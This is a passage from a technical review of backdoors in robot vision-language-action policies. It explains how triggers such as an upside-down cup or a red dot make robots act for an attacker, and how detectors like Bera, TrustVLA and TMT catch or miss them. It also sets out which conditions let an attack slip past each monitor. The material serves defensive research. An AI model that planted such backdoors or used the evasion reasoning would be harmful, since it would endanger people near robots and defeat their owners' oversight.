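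Here $\gamma$ is the average number of observations between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) uses the same law. If a user accepts one false alarm per 1,000 chunks and each chunk contains 0.02 nats, the delay is about 6.9/0.02 = 345 chunks. At 0.8 seconds per chunk, the robot would act for the attacker for more than four and a half minutes. With 1.81 nats per chunk, the delay is about four chunks, or three seconds.

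### Reaching left instead of right

The limit depends on what the detector observes. Suppose a user asks a robot to reach left half of the time and right the other half. The robot obeys unless the trigger is present, in which case it reaches the opposite way. Half of its movements still go left and half go right, so the motions have the same distribution with and without the trigger. Their KL divergence is zero, and a detector that sees only the motions can't do better than guessing, no matter how many it observes.

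Detection is easy if the detector also receives the instruction. The instruction "left" always goes with a movement to the left in normal operation and never does when the trigger is present. The total variation distance rises from 0 to 1, and a detector that flags every mismatch makes no errors. If the robot mistakenly moves opposite to the direction its policy chose in 5% of cases, the same rule catches 95% of triggered runs and flags 5% of normal ones.

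This follows from a general rule, cited by Khazraei and colleagues, that observing an additional variable can raise the KL divergence but never lower it. The variable is useful only if the monitor can interpret it. Interpreting "left" and "right" is trivial, but with "put the bowl on the plate" the monitor has the same problem as FlowHijack's end-point filter.

The LIBERO results may be a real case of this kind. Syeda and Elmahallawy's attacks there mostly aimed to reverse the robot's normal movement. OpenVLA outputs changes in position, and if positive and negative values are about equally common, reversing them hardly changes the distribution of each number, even though the robot moves the wrong way. That would explain a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.12 for attacks that worked up to half the time. State Backdoor also reverses actions, but on the SO-100 data the reversed values stood out.

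It is unclear how close FlowHijack or SilentDrift comes to the limit, because nobody has measured the KL divergence between their motions and normal ones. A similar speed curve or a smooth path doesn't guarantee that this divergence is small.

### Stealthy attacks in control theory

Control engineers have studied the same problem in machines whose sensors an attacker can falsify. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016) analyse replay attacks, in which the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later plays them back. The operator then sees normal readings whatever the machine is doing. In the systems they describe, the evidence of an attack per time step tends to zero, so a detector that watches only the readings can't count on finding the attack by watching longer.

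The remedy they analyse adds small random movements to the machine's commands and records them. Genuine readings show the effects of those movements, so replayed readings can be recognised because they reflect old commands instead. The replayed readings look normal on their own, and detecting the attack requires comparing them with the commands, much as the left-right example requires comparing motion with instruction. However, the random movements raised the cost of control by 40% in a simulated vehicle.

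Khazraei and colleagues study an attacker who falsifies camera images as well. For example, the attacker could shift a lane-keeping car's images sideways so that the car appears centred while it leaves the lane. They prove that under certain conditions such an attack can push a machine into an unsafe state while every detector that relies on the falsified data does little better than chance. One condition is that the machine is unstable without its controller, which isn't true of a typical tabletop arm.

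*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) calls an attack stealthy only if the total evidence of it stays below a fixed bound for as long as it lasts. Some earlier definitions limited the evidence per step, so a detector could eventually catch the attack by accumulating evidence. A constant shift of 1 mm per chunk would not count as stealthy under the stricter definition. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that common detectors generally treat attacks as ordinary anomalies and don't account for an attacker who is trying to stay hidden. These detectors may therefore still miss small constant errors.

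A defender is in a better position against a backdoored robot policy than against falsified sensors, because a separate camera can still show where the robot's hand goes. An attack that reliably makes the robot disobey must change the relation between the instruction and the outcome, so a monitor that can observe and interpret both could detect the attack even if the motion looks normal.

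## Bera and TrustVLA: looking for the trigger inside the model

A defender who runs the policy on their own hardware can use the model's internal state to find the part of the image that triggers the backdoor, paint over it and let the robot carry on. This doesn't require judging the policy by its motion. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defence, Bera, and *TrustVLA* presents another. Both worked well against the attacks their designers chose. The two papers share several authors at Wuhan University, so they are not independent evidence for the approach.

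Both defences work with image tokens and attention. A VLA model divides a camera image into small square patches and turns each patch into an image token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, a token takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much comes from each. For example, a token might take 70% from the bowl, 20% from the plate and 10% from the table. A patch receives a lot of attention if many tokens take much of their information from it.

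### Bera: unusual tokens that attract attention

Li and colleagues compared attention maps for images with and without a trigger. The maps looked much the same in the early layers, but in the deeper layers attention moved from the object the robot should handle to the trigger.

Bera first needs a reference for normal tokens. It takes about 20% of the runs that the robot completed successfully and collects the image tokens from the model's final layer. From these it calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Each token $b_j$ of a new image then gets the score

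$$s_j = (b_j-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b_j-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the normal variation in that direction.

Suppose a token has only two numbers. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

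The tokens (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, and each number in them is two standard deviations from its own mean. But (2, 2) scores 4.4, while (2, −2) scores 40 because one of its numbers is high and the other is low. If normal tokens follow a bell curve, 99% of them score below 9.2. With 9.2 as the threshold, Bera would flag only (2, −2).

The threshold would still flag 1% of normal tokens, or about two in an image of 196 patches, so Bera also checks attention. In each layer from the middle of the network to the end, it sorts the image tokens into six groups by the attention they receive and selects the group with the highest average. It treats a token as suspicious only if the token is in the selected group in at least one layer and is also far from the reference. This should rule out a bowl that the robot is meant to pick up, because its tokens should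 be close to the reference even if they attract attention. It may also rule out an odd reflection on the table, which can be far from the reference but attract little attention. Li and colleagues chose six groups to match the six joints of the robot's arm, although the number of joints has no obvious connection to how attention spreads over an image.

Finally, Bera masks the suspicious patches, and a separate network fills them in from their surroundings. The policy then plans its movement from the repainted image. According to the published equations, the repainting network also receives a summary of the original image, with the trigger still in it. In principle it could paint the trigger back in, though the results suggest this was rare.

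### Bera on real robots

All of Bera's published results come from real robots. The main tests used a desktop robot with two six-joint arms and two policies: OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, which is designed for grasping with a multi-fingered hand. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the camera's view. It made the robot perform a dangerous movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table, and Li and colleagues counted only those movements as a success for the attacker. The table gives percentages of 30 trials, so one trial is 3.3 points:

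| Policy and measure | Grasp can | Lift cube | Pull out tissue | Shake hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, attack success, no defence | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| OpenVLA, attack success, Bera | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| OpenVLA, normal success, no defence | 93.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| OpenVLA, normal success, Bera | 90.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| DexGraspVLA, attack success, no defence | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
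| DexGraspVLA, attack success, Bera | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| DexGraspVLA, normal success, no defence | 93.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 93.3 |
| DexGraspVLA, normal success, Bera | 90.0 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 90.0 |

In total, the robot made the dangerous movement in 224 of 240 triggered trials without a defence and in 16 of 240 with Bera. DeDe, which masks random parts of the image, was the best of six competing methods, but it left average attack success at 49% on OpenVLA and 39% on DexGraspVLA.

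Preventing the attacker's movement doesn't always mean the robot completes its task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed the intended task in 74% of triggered trials and made the attacker's movement in 8%. It failed in some other way in the remaining 18%, which is only slightly more than its normal failure rate of 14% with Bera.

Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time and scored each version by averaging its success rate on normal trials and the percentage of triggered trials without the attacker's movement. Over the four tasks, the full method scored 87.5. Removing the distance test lowered the score most, to 57.5. The method scored 68.3 when it blanked out patches instead of repainting them, and 78.8 without the attention filter.

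A checkerboard is an easy trigger to find because nothing else on the table looks like it. The researchers also tried a circular block and a red bottle cap. Attack success was higher with the bottle cap, and they suggest a trigger that fits the scene is harder to detect.

### TrustVLA: measuring evidence in every layer

TrustVLA uses attention only to suggest where a trigger might be. To decide whether there is one, it calculates an uncertainty value for every token in every layer.

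A language model ends with a component, the language-model head, that converts a token's numbers into a score $z_k$ for each of the $V$ entries in the model's vocabulary. Normally the head processes only the last layer. TrustVLA applies it to all layers, adds up the exponentials of the scores as "evidence" $E$, and calculates the uncertainty $u$:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}, \qquad u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

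With a vocabulary of four entries that all score 0, the evidence is 4 and the uncertainty is 4/12 = 0.33. If all four scores rise to 2, the evidence is 29.6 and the uncertainty drops to 0.11. TrustVLA uses the uncertainty only for comparison with normal runs, and it isn't the probability that the model is wrong.

*TrustVLA* reports that both BadVLA and INFUSE triggers make uncertainty more uniform across the image in late layers. The proposed explanation is that the trigger adds a lot of evidence to all tokens at once. Suppose, with the same small vocabulary, that a token on the bowl has evidence of 40 and a token on the table has 4, which gives uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.33. If the trigger multiplies both evidence values by ten, the uncertainties become 0.01 and 0.08, and the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07.

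The score that raises the alarm is the sum of five measurements, which TrustVLA first rescales by their normal centre and spread:

- the mean uncertainty over all tokens and layers (low is suspicious)
- the lowest uncertainty of any token in any layer (low is suspicious)
- the largest amount of evidence in any layer (high is suspicious)
- the average evidence in the late layers (high is suspicious)
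- the spread of uncertainty among the image tokens in the first layer (high is suspicious).

None of these five directly measures how uniform the late layers are, although the paper presents that as a main sign of an attack. Four of them reflect the amount of evidence, so an attack that keeps that amount normal could go unnoticed unless it changes the first layer.

The threshold comes from normal runs alone. It is a high percentile of their scores plus a safety margin.

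### Covering a region to test it

If the score exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA looks for the image region responsible. It divides the attention each image token receives in the deep layers by the attention that token receives across all layers. Suppose a token on a patch receives 0.3% of the attention overall and 0.9% in the deep layers, so its ratio is 3. Suppose a token on the bowl receives 2% overall and 2.2% in the deep layers, so its ratio is 1.1. The patch is the stronger candidate because its ratio is higher, even though the bowl receives more attention.

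From the 8 to 12 tokens with the highest ratios, TrustVLA forms compact regions of at most 16 tokens, about 6% of the image. It covers each region temporarily and calculates the score again. Let $R(X)$ be the score of image $X$, $M_S(X)$ the image with region $S$ covered, and $\tau$ the threshold. TrustVLA accepts a region only if

$$R(M_S(X)) \le \tau$$

Suppose the score is 9 and the threshold is 4. Covering the bowl lowers the score to 8, still above the threshold, so TrustVLA rejects that region. Covering the patch lowers it to 3, so TrustVLA accepts the patch, repaints it and passes the new image to the policy. If several regions qualify, it weighs the drop in the score against the area it would have to repaint. If none qualifies, it reports a threat rather than choosing a region.

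This test is stronger than a heat map, because a model can attend to a bowl that is unrelated to any backdoor. But it only shows that covering the region makes TrustVLA's own score normal. The success rates separately measure whether the robot then behaves normally.

### Results on BadVLA and INFUSE

On the four LIBERO sets, TrustVLA cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and from 100% to 2.2% for INFUSE. JPEG compression and noise left both at 100%. The attack success rate is again the share of normal success that the trigger removes. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 runs.

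| With TrustVLA (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, success without trigger | 98.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| BadVLA, success with trigger | 97.6 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| BadVLA, attack success | 0.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| INFUSE, success without trigger | 97.4 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| INFUSE, success with trigger | 97.4 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 86.6 |
| INFUSE, attack success | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

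TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 normal runs, which puts its true false-alarm rate in LIBERO below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A small test of 40 runs, all on one task, checked whether harmless changes cause false alarms. Each run had a white or grey patch in the image where it didn't trigger the backdoor, and TrustVLA flagged none of them.

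TrustVLA's uncertainty score doesn't seem necessary for detecting these two attacks. In a test on samples of internal measurements, a simple Mahalanobis detector also caught every triggered sample. With 40 normal samples for calibration, its false-alarm rate was 3.0%, compared with 2.5% for TrustVLA's score. With five, the rates were 37.0% and 17.2%. TrustVLA's score helps mainly when the user has few normal recordings, and the region search also uses it in its tests.

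The robot works almost normally once BadVLA's trigger patch is gone from the image, and most of the remaining failures came from errors in locating and repainting the patch. On LIBERO-Long, TrustVLA detected all 500 triggered runs, but the robot completed only 84.0% of them. When the researchers gave the repainting step the trigger's true location, success across the four sets averaged 96.1%, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA searched for the trigger automatically.

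A separate comparison, with 200 triggered runs per set, measured how much the covering test helps. When TrustVLA chose the region by attention alone, the robot completed 74.0% of its tasks. Choosing the region that lowered the score most when covered raised this to 81.0%, and the full method, which also merges neighbouring regions, reached 88.4%. Merging raised success on LIBERO-Long from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on LIBERO-Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%. In the main test, success on LIBERO-Goal was 88.6%, and the difference between the two results is too large to be chance. The comparison considered 12 candidate tokens instead of the usual 8, which may explain the difference.

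The method is fast enough for many robots. On LIBERO-Spatial with BadVLA, the policy took about 107 milliseconds per call. TrustVLA took 18 milliseconds in normal runs and an average of 49 in triggered runs. It searched for a region in 7.5% of the triggered calls, so a search must have taken about 0.4 seconds.

*TrustVLA* also tests two versions of BadVLA designed to make triggered images look normal to the detector. TrustVLA still flagged all 100 triggered runs and none of 100 normal ones. The paper doesn't report how close these versions' scores came to normal, so they may not have been much harder to detect than the original.

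### π0.5 and a real arm

The tests on π0.5 are more relevant to FlowHijack because π0.5 generates actions by flow matching. In simulation, TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's attack success from more than 99% to 0.4% on LIBERO-Spatial, 6.0% on LIBERO-Object, 11.8% on LIBERO-Goal and 24.1% on LIBERO-Long. The paper calls this a feasibility check and gives no false-alarm rate for π0.5.

The researchers also ran the backdoored π0.5 on a six-joint arm with two cameras, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 runs:

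| Condition | Strawberries into bowl | Stack blocks on plate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a backdoor | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

With TrustVLA, the robot performed nearly as well when the trigger was present as it did without it. But the robot did poorly on the strawberry task even without the trigger, so a user who knew what a clean π0.5 could do might have become suspicious before any trigger appeared.

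Flow matching therefore doesn't in itself prevent TrustVLA from detecting a backdoor. But BadVLA disturbs the vision-language part of π0.5, and TrustVLA measures that same part, before the part that generates the actions. The tests don't show that TrustVLA can detect a backdoor that acts mainly during action generation.

### What the attack has to leave behind

Bera and TrustVLA both work only if the trigger occupies a compact area of the image, the robot can do its task without that area, and the trigger disturbs the vision-language part of the model in a way that normal images don't.

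*TrustVLA* acknowledges the first two. It covers only visual triggers in a compact region, and it classes "semantic triggers inseparable from task objects", filters over the whole image and attackers who adapt to the defence as boundary cases. In those cases it aims to detect the attack and stop the robot.

BadVLA and INFUSE meet all three conditions. BadVLA pushes the internal representations of clean and triggered images apart, so a defence that looks for unusual representations has a large difference to detect. INFUSE's backdoor is in the vision and language components. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that the model's attention stayed on the trigger even after fine-tuning on clean data.

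An everyday trigger doesn't necessarily escape detection, since INFUSE's published trigger is a blue mug. But TrustVLA can also miss a compact trigger object. In *TMT*'s later tests on unfamiliar tasks, it flagged a smaller share of GoBA's triggered runs than of normal runs, and almost none of DropVLA's triggered runs. GoBA's trigger is a box that the robot doesn't need for its task, so TrustVLA most likely does poorly on it because GoBA disturbs the vision-language part differently or less than the attacks TrustVLA catches.

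Similarly, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that triggers in models that answer questions about images draw attention away from the text of the question and towards the image. Their defence, CleanSight, divides the attention on the image by the attention on the text, flags unusual ratios and removes the image tokens that attract too much attention. In the main tests, it reduced the success rates of six attacks from over 90% to less than 5%.

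TrojVLM was harder to stop than the other attacks. It inserts the attacker's phrase into a mostly normal answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it therefore shifts attention only mildly. FlowHijack's small-offset attack also leaves the output mostly normal, because the robot still reaches for the right object and misses slightly. The policy still has to locate the object to do that, so most of its attention may stay where it would be without the trigger.

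### FlowHijack and the upside-down cup

No published study appears to have tested Bera or TrustVLA against FlowHijack, so how the two defences would perform is a matter of inference.

The upside-down cup seems to meet the first two conditions, since it is compact and the robot doesn't need it to put a bowl on a plate. But it may not meet the third. An and colleagues argue that a good vision-language backbone learns to represent upright and upside-down cups similarly, which would explain why BadVLA mostly failed when they tried it on π0 with this trigger. FlowHijack doesn't need to separate the two representations because it redirects the velocity field.

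The backbone's output must still differ between the two cups, because the part of π0 that generates the actions receives the camera images only through that output. If the output were identical, the same noise and joint state would produce the same action, and the cup's orientation couldn't trigger anything. But a clean model that handles cups probably represents their orientation too. Both defences look for something unusual, so they could miss this difference. An and colleagues also updated the backbone when they created the backdoored model, so it may contain additional traces that nobody has looked for.

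The result of Bera's distance test would probably depend on whether the cup is new to the scene. If the reference runs contained no cups, the cup's tokens might be far from the reference, but a harmless teapot's tokens might be too. If the runs contained cups in various positions, an upside-down one would probably look normal. Bera builds its reference from successful runs, which helps if the trigger happened to be present during recording. FlowHijack would have made many of those runs fail, and Bera would leave them out. On LIBERO-Goal, where every triggered run failed, none would remain. On LIBERO-Long, about a third of the triggered runs succeeded, so some upside-down cups could still enter the reference.

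Bera's attention filter is also likely to work poorly here. It examines the vision encoder, which may process the cup like any other object on the table. The model could use the cup's orientation to choose its actions only later, when the action-generating part reads the backbone's output. A defender could record which image tokens that part attends to, but neither defence does this.

TrustVLA's alarm would probably fail too. On π0.5, it measures evidence with the language-model head, which isn't directly involved in generating the flow-matching actions, so FlowHijack can redirect those actions without raising the evidence. If the evidence score stays below the threshold, TrustVLA never starts its search. *TrustVLA* says it may be unable to localise attacks on the action side, but it assumes that the alarm still goes off and the robot then stops, and it tests no such attack.

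Painting over the cup, by contrast, would probably work if the defence could find the cup. The tests with an upright cup suggest that the backdoor needs to see the cup upside down, so replacing it with a patch of table should leave the backdoor inactive. The defence would have to paint over the cup in every camera view, and hiding it from the policy would carry the same collision risk as filtering it out. Other FlowHijack triggers are less suited to this defence, because an open drawer or a plaid shirt could easily exceed TrustVLA's limit of 6% of the image.

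TrustVLA's covering test might also find the cup if it compared planned actions instead of evidence scores. A defender could cover one object at a time, keep the starting noise fixed and check how the plan changes. Covering the upside-down cup should remove the attacker's offset even if the evidence score doesn't change. But covering a harmless obstacle would also change the plan, so the defender would still need to know which changes are normal.

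## TMT: eleven detectors tested on the same three attacks

TMT, a detector from October 2026, learns how a policy processes scenes without the trigger and raises an alarm when that processing changes. It doesn't have to locate the trigger, unlike Bera and TrustVLA, which look for a compact one in the image. *TMT*, the paper that introduced the detector, also appears to be the broadest comparison of backdoor detectors for robot policies so far. It tests eleven detectors on BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA.

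Most of the tests use OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10. The detectors learn from normal runs of three tasks, then must separate normal from triggered runs on other tasks. This setup is realistic because a household robot will get instructions that its owner never recorded. It is also hard because a detector must accept new objects, instructions and movements all at once and still react to a trigger.

### TMT's two scores

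TMT's token score measures whether the policy's input looks normal. Before the first layer of its backbone, a policy represents the images and the instruction as $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, written together as $X$. TMT trains a separate flow-matching network $f$ on tokens from normal runs. It mixes them with noise $\varepsilon$ and teaches the network to predict the direction from tokens to noise:

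$$Z = (1-t)X + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{target} = \varepsilon - X$$

Here $t$ goes from 0 at the tokens to 1 at the noise, the reverse of flow time in π0. The network is part of the detector and is unrelated to the policy's own velocity field.

While the robot works, TMT evaluates the network only at $t=0$, where no noise is mixed in. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction there is $-X$. The score is the mean squared error:

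$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

The context $c$ is the average of the tokens from the policy's previous call, which gives the network a rough indication of the upcoming scene. For example, if a familiar token is (2, 1) and the network predicts (−1.9, −1.1), the score is 0.01. If an unfamiliar token is (−3, 4) and the network predicts (1, −2), the score is 4.

A network that returned minus its input would score zero on every token, normal or not. The token score therefore works only because the network learns the right answer near its training data and does worse elsewhere. This is a problem on new tasks, where normal tokens may also be far from the training data.

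TMT's transition score measures whether the tokens change normally from one layer to the next. If $H_\ell$ is the set of tokens at layer $\ell$, the change is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of the change at that layer. A second network predicts $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$. Suppose one number in a token normally rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and $\sigma_\ell$ is 0.2, so the scaled change is 2. If the network predicts 1.9, the squared error is 0.01. If the number instead falls to 0.8 when a trigger is present, the scaled change is −1 and the squared error is 8.41.

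The score averages only the largest errors. If a trigger disturbs five of 500 tokens in this way, the average error is 0.09 over all tokens but 8.41 over the worst five.

Both thresholds come from normal runs. For the token score, TMT records the highest value in each run, takes the 99th percentile of these values and adds a margin. For the transition score, it calculates the share of normal runs that reach a value as high as the current one, and raises an alarm if that share is below a cutoff. Either score can raise the alarm by itself.

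### Choosing a layer takes a triggered run

TMT monitors the transition between one pair of layers, which it chooses after an incident. The robot first works on the familiar tasks with the token score switched on. When that score flags a run, TMT checks the run's transitions at every layer. If these are abnormal too, it selects the transition that deviates most and monitors it from then on.

Nobody has to label the run as an attack, but in practice a trigger must already have appeared once on a familiar task, and the token score must have detected it. The results on new tasks are for TMT after such a detection. The paper describes no earlier detection of this kind for the other ten detectors, so the comparison probably favours TMT.

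Detection depends heavily on which layer TMT chooses. On unfamiliar tasks, the token score alone caught 0.6% of GoBA's triggered runs and 15.2% of DropVLA's, while the transition score alone caught 83.4% and 73.6%. If a robot first encounters the trigger during a new task, its user may have only the token score. If a normal but unusual run passed both checks by mistake, TMT would choose its layer on the wrong basis.

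### Detectors borrowed from failure prediction

Five of TMT's ten rivals were designed to find backdoors: STRIP, TeCo, TrustVLA, DeDe and DUP-MS. STRIP and TeCo disturb the image and check how the output changes. DeDe checks how well a network can reconstruct the input, and DUP-MS combines Mahalanobis distances with statistics on how features change between layers. The other five look for anything unusual. Deep SVDD, for example, measures how far an input's representation lies from the centre of the normal ones.

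*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND) to reward game-playing programs for reaching new situations. RND passes each input through a network with fixed random weights and trains another network to predict the output. For a familiar input, the random network might output (0.3, −1.2) and the trained one might predict (0.3, −1.1), giving a squared error of 0.01. For an unfamiliar input, the two outputs might be (−0.5, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.4), giving a squared error of 2.32.

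Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. Ordinary training didn't produce a perfect predictor, which would make no errors on any input and so detect nothing.

*ReDiffuser* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) used RND to judge how reliable a planner's proposed decisions are. *TMT* includes only this confidence measure from *ReDiffuser* in its comparison.

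*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogpZO, which trains a flow model to map observations to noise. If an observation is normal, its noise vector $Z$ should look like a draw from a standard bell curve, so the score is the squared length of $Z$, $\lVert Z\rVert^2$. Suppose an observation is a single number that normally has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The flow then subtracts 10 and divides by 2. An observation of 11 maps to 0.5 and scores 0.25, while 18 maps to 4 and scores 16.

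*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which combines two signals. The first comes from applying RND to the policy's internal representation of the observation. The second is how much the planned actions vary when the policy generates several chunks for the same scene, which FIPER measures by sorting the sampled movements into bins and computing their entropy.

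Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty better than variance does here because a robot may have several good options. Suppose five of ten samples move the hand 10 cm left and five move it 10 cm right, around either side of an obstacle. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A more uncertain policy might spread its ten samples evenly at 2 cm intervals from 9 cm left to 9 cm right. Its variance is only 33 cm², but with one sample per bin, its entropy is 2.3 nats.

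FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period. In tests on five single-task policies, this rule flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. When Römer and colleagues let either signal raise the alarm, the rates rose to 100% and 95%.

*TMT* tests only the novelty half of FIPER. The entropy half may be missing because OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same chunk for a given input, so there would be no spread to measure. The full version might not detect more backdoors, because a policy that confidently picks up the attacker's box should have low entropy, and FIPER would then raise no alarm however novel the scene was.

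### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Each entry gives the percentage of triggered runs that the detector flagged, followed by its false-alarm rate:

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0 |
| FIPER (novelty only) | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 |
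| RND | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 |
| LogpZO | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 |
| Deep SVDD | 0 / 43.7 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 20.0 / 16.8 |
| STRIP | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| TeCo | 0.6 / 7.7 | 5.7 / 0.9 | 6.0 / 1.6 |
| DeDe | 0.6 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 6.9 | 0 / 0 |
| DUP-MS | 0 / 0.3 | 4.9 / 0 | 1.6 / 2.0 |

TMT, TrustVLA and ReDiffuser detected every BadVLA run, on average as soon as the trigger appeared. This fits the large change BadVLA causes in the model's internal representations.

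GoBA, whose individual movements look ordinary, was much harder to detect. ReDiffuser fell from 100% to 15.1%. TrustVLA did worse than chance, flagging half of the normal runs and fewer than a fifth of the triggered ones. TMT was the only detector that caught most of the triggered runs.

TMT's false-alarm rate of 8.6% would still be a nuisance. If one run in a thousand contained a trigger, TMT would raise about 103 false alarms for every attack it caught. The percentages suggest 350 normal runs spread over seven tasks, so the 30 false alarms could come mostly from one difficult task. Other tasks might give quite a different rate.

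Against DropVLA, TMT caught 73.6% of the triggered runs with no false alarms. The trigger here was a red dot in the image together with the word "carefully" in the instruction. TMT's alarms came an average of 5.7 policy calls after the trigger. If each call covers eight steps at 20 steps per second, that is more than two seconds. The gripper opens almost at once, so the robot has probably dropped the knife before the alarm. FIPER's average delay was 49 calls, or about 20 seconds.

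TrustVLA's 0.4% against DropVLA seems to be a single run, and its alarm came before the trigger did.

Deep SVDD's results against GoBA show clearly what goes wrong on new tasks. Its detection and false-alarm rates are both 42.86%, or three sevenths, and its alarms came at the first call. The simplest explanation is that it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks, with or without the trigger, because those tasks were new.

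Several detectors rated normal runs as more suspicious than triggered ones. Against GoBA, RND's AUC was 0.189 and LogpZO's was 0.138, far below chance. A possible explanation is that a normal run of a new task may need movements that the three familiar tasks don't contain, while GoBA's runs always turn into a plain pick-and-place, which may have looked more familiar. *TMT* doesn't test this explanation.

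### Good rankings and bad thresholds

STRIP had the second-best AUC against GoBA, 0.94 to TMT's 0.983, but it caught only 4% of the triggered runs. A detector can rank runs well and still miss most of the triggered ones if its threshold is far too high.

Suppose normal runs of the familiar tasks score up to 9.5, so the user sets the threshold at 10. On the new tasks, four normal runs score 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four triggered runs score 4.5, 6, 7 and 9. The triggered run scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairings of a triggered run with a normal one, so the AUC is 0.94. But no run reaches 10, so the detector catches none of the attacks. A threshold of 5.5 would have caught three of the four without a false alarm, but the user would need normal runs of the new tasks to find it.

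TMT had the same problem. Its threshold missed a quarter of the triggered runs in the DropVLA attack, even though its AUC was 1.000, which means a better threshold would have caught essentially all of them with hardly any false alarms.

FIPER's AUC against BadVLA was 0.000, which means perfect separation in the wrong direction. DUP-MS's AUC was 0.001.

Reversing the alarm so that it reacts to low scores would not solve the problem, because FIPER's AUC against DropVLA would fall from 0.955 to 0.045. A user who doesn't know the attack can't know which direction is right. An alarm that reacts to both unusually high and unusually low scores could in principle catch both attacks, but setting its lower threshold would require knowing how low normal scores go on unseen tasks. *TMT* reports no test of such an alarm.

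### When the detectors know every task

In another test, the detectors could learn from normal runs of all the tasks. The results for GoBA changed completely:

| Detector | AUC, new tasks | AUC, all tasks known | Detected / false alarms, all tasks known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 0.983 | 0.996 | 95.4 / 0.6 |
| LogpZO | 0.138 | 0.985 | 99.6 / 11.6 |
| ReDiffuser | 0.626 | 0.979 | 69.0 / 4.4 |
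| FIPER (novelty only) | 0.297 | 0.976 | 69.6 / 3.8 |
| RND | 0.189 | 0.972 | 85.8 / 3.4 |
| STRIP | 0.940 | 0.949 | 80.4 / 3.0 |
| DUP-MS | 0.841 | 0.932 | 99.2 / 62.8 |
| DeDe | 0.631 | 0.906 | 66.8 / 5.0 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.336 | 0.731 | 61.8 / 4.0 |
| TeCo | 0.662 | 0.612 | 68.0 / 49.8 |
| TrustVLA | 0.268 | 0.325 | 18.6 / 22.2 |

RND's detection rate rose from almost zero to 85.8%. STRIP's rose from 4% to 80.4% although its AUC hardly changed, which supports the view that its threshold was the problem. TrustVLA still performed poorly, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain its failure against GoBA.

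TMT's token score also did well on its own, catching 95.4% of GoBA's triggered runs and all of DropVLA's. Removing the context from the previous call lowered the full detector's detection rate for GoBA from 95.4% to 89.8% and raised its average delay from 3.1 to 6.7 calls.

A factory robot that does the same few jobs every day is close to this setting, so its owner could use an older, simpler detector than TMT and expect reasonable results against attacks like these. A household robot is closer to the setting with new tasks.

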